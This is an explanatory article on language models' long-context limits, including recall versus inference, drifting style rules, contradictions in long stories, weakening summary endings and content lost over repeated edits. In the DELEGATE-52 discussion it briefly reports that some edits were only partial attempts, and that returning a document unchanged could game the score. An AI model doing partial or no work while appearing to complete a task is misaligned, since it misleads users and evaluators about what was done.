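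The trade-off was much better in shorter contexts. Averaged over all the lengths tested, ChatGPT-5-mini lost only 6 points on stated facts, from 96% to 90%, and gained 16 on avoiding inventions, from 74% to 90%. A similar instruction also worked well in Mohammadi's pilot, where the source material was short. A rule against invention seems safest when the source text is short. When it is very long, an answer of "not mentioned" may be wrong, so the writer should search the document.

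Models can be worse at making inferences from a text than at finding facts stated in it, and this matters for writing too. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 68% of the facts but made only 48% of the inferences. An inference often depends on passages that share few words with the question. For example, chapter 2 of a novel might say that the harbourmaster cannot swim, and the writer might later ask for a scene in which the harbourmaster "dives off the quay". The request doesn't mention swimming. A model can learn that diving and swimming are related, but the match is weaker than for the question "Can the harbourmaster swim?" Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well on both kinds of question, so the gap isn't inevitable.

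In a second experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through the text in nine different patterns, filling the context window each time. They report that some models' performance collapses when facts are dispersed. The most dramatic result was for ChatGPT-5-mini, which found all ten facts when they were spread evenly and none when most were clustered tightly around the middle. They calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 trials.

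That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but the model answered all 30 questions of a quiz in one response. Answering "not mentioned" to every question would score 0% on facts, 0% on inferences and 100% on avoiding inventions. ChatGPT-5-mini got those scores in all four quizzes where it found no facts, one of which used the ordinary prompt. The zeros may therefore come from a few blanket refusals rather than dozens of separate failures. The zeros were also more common when the facts were clustered in one region than when they were spread widely, which fits poor recall of the middle of a text better than difficulty with scattered facts.

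Claude Haiku 4.5's results better support the idea that scattering itself does harm. The model made only 20% of the inferences when the ten facts were divided between the two ends of the text, usually the strongest positions, compared with 48% when the facts were together in one paragraph. This evidence is still limited to one quiz per prompt, with ten inference questions in each. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest attention dilution as one possible cause, but they can't test this because companies don't disclose enough about how their models work.

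### What the newest scores measure

Developers and testing companies publish long-context scores for newer and stronger models. These scores depend heavily on the task, because some tests only require a model to find a passage, while others require it to combine many passages.

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) gives the model a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. The model must then reproduce one particular answer. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". A writer who has rewritten an opening eight times in one chat and asks for the third version back sets the model much the same task.

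OpenAI reports that, on the version with eight identical requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% in those of 512,000 to 1 million. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts. That seems fair for finding and copying the right passage. The scores also count against a claim, repeated in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, that models may effectively use only 10–20% of their stated context window.

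GraphWalks is a harder test, in which the model receives a long list of connections between points and has to trace them. *Section 6*, a set of notes on an earlier Claude model, explains that the points have random hexadecimal names, so the names offer no clues. In the easier task, the model lists every point that leads directly to a given one. In the harder task, called breadth-first search, it starts from one point and follows connections outwards, step by step. The scores combine how many of the correct points the model lists with how many of its listed points are correct.

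According to Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 97.5 on the easier task with 1 million tokens. On the harder task, it scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens but only 79.4 with 1 million. The model can read a list that long, but it makes more mistakes when each step depends on the one before. Working out who could have known a secret by chapter 20 of a novel also involves dependent steps, because the model has to trace the secret through every scene in which one character told another.

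AA-LCR uses real documents. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed it to resemble office work in which a model must combine information from several reports and reason from it. *AA-LCR v1.1* (Artificial Analysis) lists documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. In November 2026, the highest scores were 88.7% for Kimi K3, 88.3% for Step 5 Preview and 86.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even the best model therefore failed more than one question in ten, with at most a tenth as much text as the longest MRCR conversations contain.

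The test most like writing a briefing may be MLCR-AA, in which models combine information from long, fragmented medical records. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Sol as the most accurate model, at 98.9%. The main score also requires answers to be complete, and one of the leading models got 61.1% on it. Much of the difference probably comes from omissions. A writer who checked every sentence of such a briefing against the records would find nearly all of it correct but could still miss what was left out.

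These scores don't allow a full comparison of current models, because developers choose which tests to publish. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven well-known families of long-context tests in the main results tables of four flagship releases and found none. The tables featured programming and agent tasks instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, also has no long-context test in its results table, and the long-context chapter of the Fable 5.1 system card contains only a programming test.

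### Reciting a rule and following it

A model can find an instruction, quote it correctly and still break it. In Virtualization Review's *Why AI Writing Has a Long-Term Memory Problem*, the technology writer Brien Posey describes using an AI tool to turn the chapters of a book into podcast scripts. The opening prompt, which included the rules for the scripts, was about 3,000 words long. The first script seemed good, though it left out some details and whole sections. The second broke a few of the style rules. The third was unusable because the tool wrote an interview with Posey, when the rules called for two anonymous people chatting about the book.

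Posey then asked the tool what the rules were, and it recited them, so the text was still available. Posey gives typical lengths of 5,000 words for a chapter and 8,000 for a script, so by the third request the conversation held about 34,000 words. That many words is about 45,000 tokens, far below the limits of current models. The prompt with the rules made up less than a tenth of the conversation.

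Posey suggests that the model gave its own scripts as much authority as the rules and the book, so each small departure became part of the pattern for the next script. This fits the gradual decline, but it doesn't explain why the final script was an interview, since neither of the earlier ones was. The rest of the conversation may also have diluted the rules. Posey's account covers one project with an unnamed tool, so it can't settle the question.

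Recall tests such as MRCR are weak evidence of how well a model will follow a style sheet. A question about the rules closely matches their text, which makes them easy to find. But when the model is halfway through a sentence about breakfast clubs, a rule about the word "students" has to influence its choice of word even though nothing in the sentence resembles the rule.

A model also has to follow a rule every time it applies while writing, whereas it can pass a recall test by recalling the rule once. Suppose a report refers to schoolchildren 60 times and the model picks the required word, "pupils", 98% of the time. If the choices are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is about 30%. If the style sheet has a dozen such rules, a long draft would usually break at least one of them somewhere.

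Developers say newer models are better at keeping track of instructions. According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements without dropping the old ones. Anthropic's automated audit found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. Neither finding is specifically about style rules in long drafts.

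*Long Context LLM Benchmark for Complex AI Interactions* (Cisar and Steuck, 2026) describes a test that comes closer. Innodata, the data company where Cisar and Steuck work, wrote conversations of several turns with attached files, and a panel of judges grades each response against criteria written for that case. The test targets failures such as forgetting an instruction from three turns earlier or answering from memory when the relevant document is in the conversation. The results are preliminary, and Innodata has a commercial interest in showing that such failures matter because it sells data to AI developers.

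A writer can check a rule about wording without relying on the model's memory. Searching the finished draft for "students" takes a few seconds and finds every slip. Rules about tone, emphasis or who is speaking can't be checked by searching, so someone has to read the draft with the style sheet beside it.

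## Do long drafts contradict themselves?

Long drafts do contradict themselves, but estimates of how often vary widely. Most estimates come from other language models used as checkers, which differ in how many contradictions they find. For strong models writing stories of similar length, published figures range from about one contradiction in every 11 stories to about eight per story.

### A test with 2,000 story requests

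The best-known test is ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in Stories*. They took stories from seven public collections and had the model o4-mini turn each into a request for a new story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. One request is for a story about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who meets a bull moose on a late delivery. Of the 2,000 requests, 751 give only a minimal plot, 432 give an opening to continue, 422 give an outline to expand, and 395 give a fixed beginning and end.

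The researchers sort consistency errors into five categories, with 19 subtypes. The examples come from stories that models wrote.

| Category | Typical errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates or durations, effects without causes, dropped plot threads | The label on a box of donated books says 1983, but a character remembers her grandmother donating them in the late 1970s |
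| Characterisation | Forgotten memories or abilities, knowledge a character could not have | A student who rarely speaks in class stands up and boasts to everyone |
| World-building | Broken rules, customs or geography | A lady in Victorian London sends a message from her iPhone |
| Factual detail | Changed appearances, names or numbers | Dorian's blue eyes become emerald |
| Narrative style | Shifts in perspective, tone or style | The narration switches between first and third person within a paragraph |

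The checker is also o4-mini, and it works in four steps. It first searches the story for suspicious passages, using a separate prompt for each category. It then compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, explains the conflict and names the type of error. Finally, it produces a structured report that gives the position of every quotation, so a person can look it up.

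Some of the contradictions the paper reports are unconvincing. In one of its examples, a narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says it has been about six years. The checker reads this as ten years in one place and six in another, but the statements agree if the story takes place around 1996. In another example, a character lives under a ruined opera house and describes a night when it was full of life, but that could have been an earlier night. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a deliberate contradiction, such as a surprise ending, from a mistake.

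### Errors per 10,000 words

Longer stories have more room for errors, so the researchers divide by length. Consistency error density is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

density = errors / (words / 10,000)

A 9,000-word story with three errors has a density of about 3.3 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density of its stories. This gives short stories a lot of influence, because a single error in a 1,000-word story produces a density of 10.

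| Model | Density | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

The best open models came close to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while other open models did several times worse. MiniMax-M1 made about as many errors per story as Claude, but its stories were a sixth as long. GPT-4o matched GPT-5's error count only because it stopped after about 1,200 words. To account for length, Li and colleagues also rank the models on each request by words/(1 + errors), so an error-free story of 8,000 words beats one of 800. On that measure, Claude moves up to second place, ahead of Gemini.

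Most models did worst when they had only a minimal plot to work from. Claude's density was 0.670 on those requests and 0.387 when it continued an existing opening. GPT-5 did worst when both the beginning and the end were fixed.

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, although the correlation was much stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.973) than for Claude (0.478). Errors would have grown faster if every pair of facts in a story were equally likely to conflict. A story that states 100 facts has 4,950 pairs and one that states 200 has 19,900, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the errors.

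### Which details go wrong, and where

Factual and timeline errors are the most common, making up about 85% of Claude's errors in the five categories. Factual errors also tend to occur in the same stories as errors of characterisation (correlation 0.30) and world-building (0.26), while style errors are almost unrelated to the rest. A factual error such as a wrong eye colour is therefore a modest reason to check the same draft for other errors.

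For six of the seven subtypes of contradiction that Li and colleagues report, the original fact appears 20% to 24% of the way through a story, on average, and the contradiction at 34% to 49%. They say contradictions cluster between 40% and 60%, but most of their averages are earlier. The gap between fact and contradiction is widest for geographical errors, at 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. For the seventh subtype, confused perspective, the gap is under 5%, so rereading a page or two should be enough to find most of those errors.

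These positions are surprisingly early. If each error were a contradiction between two randomly placed passages, the later passage would be about two-thirds of the way through the story on average. Models may introduce most of their facts near the start and contradict them soon afterwards, or the checker may miss more errors in later chapters. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, so it doesn't justify skipping the ending when checking a draft.

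### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a probability. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

H = −(p_1 log2 p_1 + p_2 log2 p_2 + … + p_K log2 p_K)

Here p_1 to p_K are the probabilities of the K most likely candidates. Suppose the next word is the colour of a character's eyes. If four colours are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If "blue" has a probability of 97% and three other colours have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

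Li and colleagues calculated the average entropy in stories by two open models from the Qwen family. For the smaller model, entropy averaged 1.28 bits in the passages with errors and 1.07 bits in the text as a whole, a difference of 19%. For the larger model, the difference was 12%. This fits the idea that a model which has lost track of a detail chooses among several plausible ones. The researchers suggest that software could check for consistency whenever entropy passes a threshold.

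They did not test such an alarm, and it might go off too often. Names, numbers and descriptions are less predictable than ordinary connecting words even when they are correct, and the first mention of a character's eye colour should be uncertain because the model is making it up. It would be better to compare wrong details with correct ones of the same kind.

### How many errors the checker misses

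These low densities mean little unless the checker finds most of the errors. To test it, Li and colleagues had a model plant 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories, with 200 contradictions in each category. The checker made 622 reports, of which 550 were correct, a precision of 88%. It found only 55% of the planted errors (its recall), and 35% of the errors of style.

If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, multiplying a density by 0.884/0.55 gives a better estimate. Claude's rises from 0.52 to about 0.84 errors per 10,000 words. But the checker also made 72 reports that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story, which is almost as many as it reported in total for an average story by Claude. Some of the 72 may have been genuine errors already in the stories, but false alarms could still explain part of the differences between the best models.

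A later study, *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), found far more errors using 100 of the same requests, a newer judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and revised instructions. Wan and Chen also noticed that the released ConStory-Bench code counts each subtype of error only once per story, however many contradictions the checker flags. Counted this way, stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one pass had 5.4 errors per 10,000 words, nearly 50 times GPT-5's original score. Counting every flagged contradiction gave 8.0. Factual and timeline errors still made up about 70% of the total.

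Luna is a newer model than GPT-5, so a real decline of that size is hard to believe, and the instructions clearly matter. The judge read 20 stories twice, and Wan and Chen checked every report by hand. They had instructed the judge to report only errors that came after a marker in the text, but the marker was missing in one run. In the other, it stood before the first chapter. With the marker, the judge made nearly three times as many reports, with about the same precision, and its share of the confirmed errors found rose from about 38% to 91%.

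Using the same judge model doesn't make scores comparable either. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, GPT-5's stories scored 0.185 with one memory system and 1.125 with another. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports densities in the "low single digits" for a story-writing system run on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models. Scores within one study can show which system is more consistent, but a novelist can't use them to predict how many errors a draft will contain.

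### What people notice

Human readers also miss many errors. Two professional web novelists read the 200 stories in the ConStory-Bench validation and found an average of 14% of the planted errors, according to the paper's table (the text gives 17%). They earned a dollar per story and finished within two days, so the result is better evidence of what hurried readers find than of what a careful editor would. People miss errors in shorter texts too. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), reviewers re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources and found errors in 128.

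Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, took more care to establish the correct answers. They started with short stories by human authors, mostly old tales and legends, and picked a fact from the first act of each. A model rewrote the story as if that fact were false, and software joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people judged whether each result contained a genuine contradiction, and the researchers kept the 207 stories, about 70% of the total, in which most judges found one. They added 207 unaltered stories, so guessing would be right half the time.

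Nine students of English judged a sample of these stories, which averaged 731 words, and were right 76% of the time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did equally well. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best model was right only 61% of the time, and most scored close to chance. Letting the models reason for longer rarely helped.

The students mostly overlooked details, while the models flagged contradictions that weren't there, such as a character's bluff or magic in a fairy tale. In one story, a character refused to try any suit more than once and then tried several suits, which a model marked as inconsistent. A writer who uses a model to look for plot holes should therefore read both of the flagged passages before changing anything.

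Ahuja and colleagues then used their best detector on text that models had written. It flagged errors in 14% of the original stories and in 27% to 53% of the models' modern retellings, depending on the model. It also flagged errors in at least 45% of summaries of about 1,000 words, compared with 31% of their originals. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake it from a year-long sleep, and it chases the prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon gave chase while it should have been asleep, even though each remaining sentence was true to the source.

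All these models are now old, and the detector's false alarms make the percentages unreliable as absolute rates. The comparison with human originals is still useful because the same detector was used on both.

### Whole novels

Checking for contradictions is harder at book length. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated model-written books that averaged 49,000 words. They read only five passages from each, but the researchers still thought the length made the narrative hard to follow. Automatic judges have a similar problem. Wan and Chen had one read whole stories by an early version of their system, and it reported 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000. The number of contradictions reported per word fell by about half, with no sign that the writing had improved.

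They solved this by letting the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. They applied this to stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote chapter by chapter from an outline and a running summary. The density was 6.7 for stories of 10,000 words, 9.0 for 20,000, 9.1 for 50,000 and 9.4 for 100,000. Part of the increase is artificial, because the judge counts dropped plot threads from the whole story while the formula divides by the length of the last section alone. Without dropped threads, the densities are 5.8, 7.8, 7.4 and 7.4, so the rate rises at first and then levels off. If the earlier chapters resemble the last ones, a 100,000-word novel would contain more than 70 reported contradictions.

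One of these novels is about a videotape that plants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so the plot depends on birth dates. Dr Vale is born in 1961 in one chapter and in 1963 near the end. Another character's birth date changes from March to October 1994. The judge reported 25 contradictions in the last four chapters, most of them in dates, ages and personal histories.

A flat error rate could also mean that the judge loses information from the early chapters. To test for this, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements, some of them 101,000 words apart, and the judge detected every pair. A weaker judge's detection rate had fallen from 93% in the shorter stories to 53% in the longer ones. However, the planted contradictions were obvious, so the test shows little about how well the judge detects subtle ones.

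The judge also over-reports. Of 24 planted pairs that did not conflict, it flagged six as the type of contradiction being tested and 19 as having some kind of fault. It listed each real planted contradiction under about four subtypes on average. The 70 or more reports in a novel may so represent a few dozen separate mistakes or fewer, but finding them would still take a long time.

### Long summaries get worse towards the end

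ConStory-Bench covers only fiction, though Li and colleagues note that reports and academic papers also need to be consistent. The closest evidence for non-fiction concerns a different fault, statements that the source doesn't support. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarise Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in up to 30% of the original length.

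The researchers broke each sentence of a summary into separate facts. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how well the best-matching part of the source supported each fact. The researchers then divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each. For Llama 3.1 8B and the longest articles, the averages were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The last part scored nearly 0.11 below the average of the first four. This drop ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 across article lengths, and it also appeared in summaries of research papers and government reports. Mistral 7B was the exception and often scored lowest at the beginning.

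Weaker endings don't seem to be a natural feature of summaries. In news summaries written by people, support for the facts dipped in the middle and recovered by the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that as a model's answer grows, the model gives more attention to its own text and less to the source. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral gave all three about the same amount. This is a correlation in two models, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

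This pattern in summaries differs from the one in stories, where reported contradictions appeared before the halfway point on average. One reason may be that a model writing a summary only has to remember the source, which it has from the start but moves further from with each sentence. A model writing a story keeps adding facts to remember, and later scenes can contradict them. Yang and colleagues also scored every part of each summary, whereas the ConStory-Bench checker had to find errors itself and may have missed more of them in later chapters.

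When Llama summarised an article in sections and then merged the results, the drop in score at the end shrank from about 10 points to 2, and the last part's score rose from 0.64 to 0.75. A writer can do the same by asking for a summary of each chapter of a long report. The merged summary still needs checking, because merging can cut an important sentence.

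## What happens to a document that a model revises many times?

A document that a model revises many times usually loses or changes some of its content, even if every request is clear and the whole text fits easily in the context window. In a large test of repeated editing, the three best models had damaged about a quarter of the content, on average, after 20 edits. A few large failures caused most of the damage. The test used models from early 2026 and tasks that differ from ordinary revision in important ways, so it is better evidence of how damage builds up than of how much damage to expect from a current model.

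### An edit and its inverse

Edits are hard to grade automatically because there are many good ways to change a text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) got around this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by using reversible edits. A model edits a document according to an instruction, then edits the result according to the opposite instruction. A perfect model would end this round trip with the original document.

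The researchers, who work at Microsoft, called the test DELEGATE-52 because it covers 52 kinds of document, including Python programs, sheet music, recipes, screenplays and earnings statements. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and the second is to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If a payment is missing at the end or an amount is different, at least one of the two edits went wrong, although the test can't show which. Other tasks for this ledger include converting the amounts to euros and changing the file format.

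Each edit takes place in a new session, where the model receives the current files and one instruction but no record of earlier edits. Laban told the news site VentureBeat that the models can't tell which half of a round trip they are doing. They can't restore the original from memory and have no long conversation to lose track of, so any damage comes from rewriting text in the context window.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on 310 sets of files. Each set has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (up to about 3,750 words), several pairs of edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors. Hack Club's distractors include its chart of accounts and expenses policy. A run is ten round trips, or 20 edits. Most sets have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs repeat within a run.

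### How the score works

After each round trip, software compares the document with the original. The result is the reconstruction score:

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

Here k is the number of edits so far, s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote a separate measure for each kind of document, so a score of 0.81, or 81%, doesn't mean that exactly 81% of the words survived.

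For a recipe, the software separates the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Suppose that after several edits the ingredients are a 90% match to the original, the steps 75% and the tips 100%. The score is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.86. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg or listing the ingredients in another order does not.

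A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 examine 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them. About one edit in six was only a partial attempt. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The researchers also tried replacing their specialised measures by simply asking GPT-5.4 to rate how close two versions were in meaning. When the versions were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores. Models used this way tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals. A writer who asks a chat application whether its revision kept everything could easily be falsely reassured in the same way.

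### Scores after 20 edits

The table shows the scores of six of the 19 models. The last column shows what each would have scored if every round trip had preserved the same share of the remaining content as the first did.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20, at the first round trip's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
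| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | under 1% |

The average across all 19 models was about 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a quick trial is a poor way to choose a model for a long project.

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after the first round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had kept losing content at the initial rate, it would have finished with about 56% (0.943^10). The other models also lost less than a constant rate would predict. One likely reason is that some edits were repeated. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat a single pair of edits ten times, and it finished with 87%, compared with 67% when it cycled through different pairs. Each kind of edit seems to introduce its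 own errors, mostly in the first few repetitions.

The losses slowed but continued when the researchers extended the runs to 100 edits by repeating the same tasks. GPT-5.4's score fell from about 73% after 20 edits to 59% after 100.

### A few large failures

The average score falls smoothly, but individual documents degrade in sudden drops. In most round trips, a strong model returned the document almost intact. Occasionally the score dropped by ten points or more in one round trip, which Laban and colleagues call a critical failure. These failures caused 81% of the total losses for GPT-5.4 and 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

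GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of its runs. If the risk had stayed the same in every round trip, 78% of its runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end. Only 55% did, which suggests that some documents and edits are much riskier than others. Critical failures lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 26 points per run, averaged over all runs. This works out to about 48 points for each run that had at least one, while documents in the other runs had only modest damage.

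Stronger models had fewer of these failures, and had them later. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one in 38% of its runs, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. The stronger models were not much better at avoiding small errors.

This pattern makes it risky to trust a model because its first few revisions were good. The fifth could still ruin a section, and a writer who checks only the final version will struggle to tell when the damage happened. VentureBeat also concludes that people should review the work during the process. Laban recommends building applications around short tasks that are easy to inspect. A writer can also save a copy before each request, which makes a large failure easy to undo once someone notices it.

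### Missing text and altered text

Laban and colleagues divided the losses into deletion, where content has gone, and corruption, where it is still there but wrong. They counted the items in each document, such as ingredients or ledger entries, before and after editing. If a recipe started with ten ingredients and now has nine, its coverage is 0.9. With a score of s,

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s

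If the recipe's score is 0.7, it has lost 0.1 to deletion and 0.2 to corruption.

Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the losses in the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method can understate deletion, because if a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the count stays the same and the whole loss is classified as corruption. When the researchers sorted individual failures by type, deletions made up 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 43% of GPT-4o's, a smaller gap between strong and weak models.

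As models improve, the damage may therefore become rarer but harder to see. The writer will notice if the charity's ten-page report comes back with eight pages, but if it comes back at full length, she will probably miss that the cost of a breakfast has changed from £1.85 to £1.58 unless she compares the two versions.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

To isolate the effect of length, Laban and colleagues cut five documents of about 10,000 tokens down to smaller sizes and gave GPT-5.4 the same editing tasks at each size, without distractors.

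| Document size | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. This harm from length grew about fivefold while the number of edits grew tenfold, so it did not accelerate, although the researchers describe it as snowballing.

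The longest documents here had only about 7,500 words, and all five were essentially lists, such as a calendar and a ledger, so the results can't be extended to an 80,000-word novel. They do suggest that when an edit concerns only one section, it is safer to give the model just that section.

Distractors did little harm at first but more after many edits. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score from 94.3% to 94.7% after two edits, and from 71.5% to 77.8% after 20. Three other OpenAI models gained between 3 and 8 points after 20 edits. Old drafts and background notes can therefore make a long series of revisions worse even if they make no visible difference to the first revision.

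In single round trips by GPT-5.2, edits that split, merged or classified material scored very slightly below average, and small local changes to wording scored very slightly above it. Combining different kinds of operation mattered more. The average score was 94.0% for edits that required one kind and 82.6% for those that required five. A writer who wants a report reordered, converted to the past tense and adapted for a new audience may do better to make three requests, and check each result, than to ask for everything at once.

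### Fiction and other prose

Models generally damaged prose more than code. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98% on Python after 20 edits, and Python was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models scored that high. Laban and colleagues used each document's share of common words, such as pronouns and prepositions, to measure how closely it resembled ordinary prose. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on documents with more of these words and slightly better on repetitive ones.

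Scores varied widely between kinds of writing. The table shows the ranges after 20 edits, taken from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. LaTeX is a format that many academics use for papers.

| Document | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 90–95% | 80–90% | 95–98% |
| Screenplays | 90–95% | 80–90% | 90–95% |
| Emails | 95–98% | 80–90% | 55–70% |
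| LaTeX documents | 80–90% | 70–80% | 55–70% |
| Recipes | 55–70% | 70–80% | under 55% |
| Earnings statements | 55–70% | 55–70% | under 55% |
| Job listings | under 55% | under 55% | under 55% |

Laban and colleagues name fiction as an example of a field where models do worse, yet all three of these models scored higher on fiction than their own overall averages. The scoring method may explain this. A short story has no ingredients or ledger entries to count, so the researchers used a separate method developed for judging creative writing. That method may leave a good deal of damage undetected, since GPT-5 Nano scored between 70% and 80% on fiction but averaged only 10% across all fields. It did not produce high scores for every model, however, as GPT-4o scored below 55%.

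A story could get a high score because the writing was still good, even if some of its facts had changed. A novelist therefore can't tell from the results whether a harbourmaster who couldn't swim in the original draft would still be unable to swim after the edits. The low scores for earnings statements are more informative, because earnings statements, like business reports, mix explanation with figures that have to stay exact.

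### Tools did not prevent the damage

In the main test, models had to write out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also ran four OpenAI models in a simple harness, software that gives a model tools and files. These models could read, write and delete files and run Python programs, so in principle they could have changed only the relevant lines.

All four models did worse with the harness, losing about 6 points on average. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. Scores fell even though the harness let the models ignore the distractors, and they never opened most of them.

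The models often rewrote whole files anyway. GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its tasks and used only a program in 45%. The older GPT-4.1 rewrote whole files in 75% and used only a program in 10%. Laban told VentureBeat that models can't yet write reliable programs as they work for so many kinds of file, so they rewrite the files instead, which is more error-prone. He recommends specialised tools, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger.

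The harness also had no command for replacing one passage with another. To change a single sentence, a model had to write a program to do it or rewrite the whole file. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the targeted editing that many writing and programming applications now offer.

### Microsoft's reply

After the paper attracted wide attention, the researchers published a response, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They call DELEGATE-52 a stress test in which a model makes many changes with little human checking. They say it didn't measure whether the models completed the tasks or satisfied their users. They add that the harness was deliberately simple and does not represent commercial products built for particular kinds of work. Such products can reduce the damage by checking each result and using tools designed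 for one kind of file.

These are fair limits on what the test shows. The reply is less useful as reassurance, because Microsoft gives no figures for how much the extra checks help and stands by the main finding that strong models lost between 19% and 34% of a document's fidelity over 20 edits. Many writers work in an ordinary chat window, where their own reading is the only check between revisions.

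Models released since the test would probably lose less than those in the table. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished with 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, with 71.5%. Laban expects models to reach the top of the scale soon if progress continues at that rate. Laban also says that the test is small compared with the files that real organisations handle, so a near-perfect score would not show that models can revise long documents without losing content.

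### Are reversible edits like ordinary revision?

Most revisions cannot be reversed. If the charity's writer asks the model to cut the report by a third, nobody could reconstruct the full report from the result. Laban and colleagues exclude such requests and open-ended ones such as "improve the writing style", which have no single inverse. For other edits that would normally destroy information, they have the model keep a record. For example, a model that reorders a document's sections also saves a file listing their original order.

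The round trip also includes work that a writer would not normally request. Someone who splits a ledger into categories usually wants to keep the categories, so errors in merging them again would do no harm in practice. If the two halves of GPT-5.4's first round trip did equal damage, each edit kept about 97% of the document (the square root of 0.943). The test's 20 edits would then correspond to between ten and 20 ordinary ones.

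A model can also score well while editing poorly. It would lose no points for reorganising a report badly but reversibly, because the score measures how well content survives editing, not whether the edit was good.

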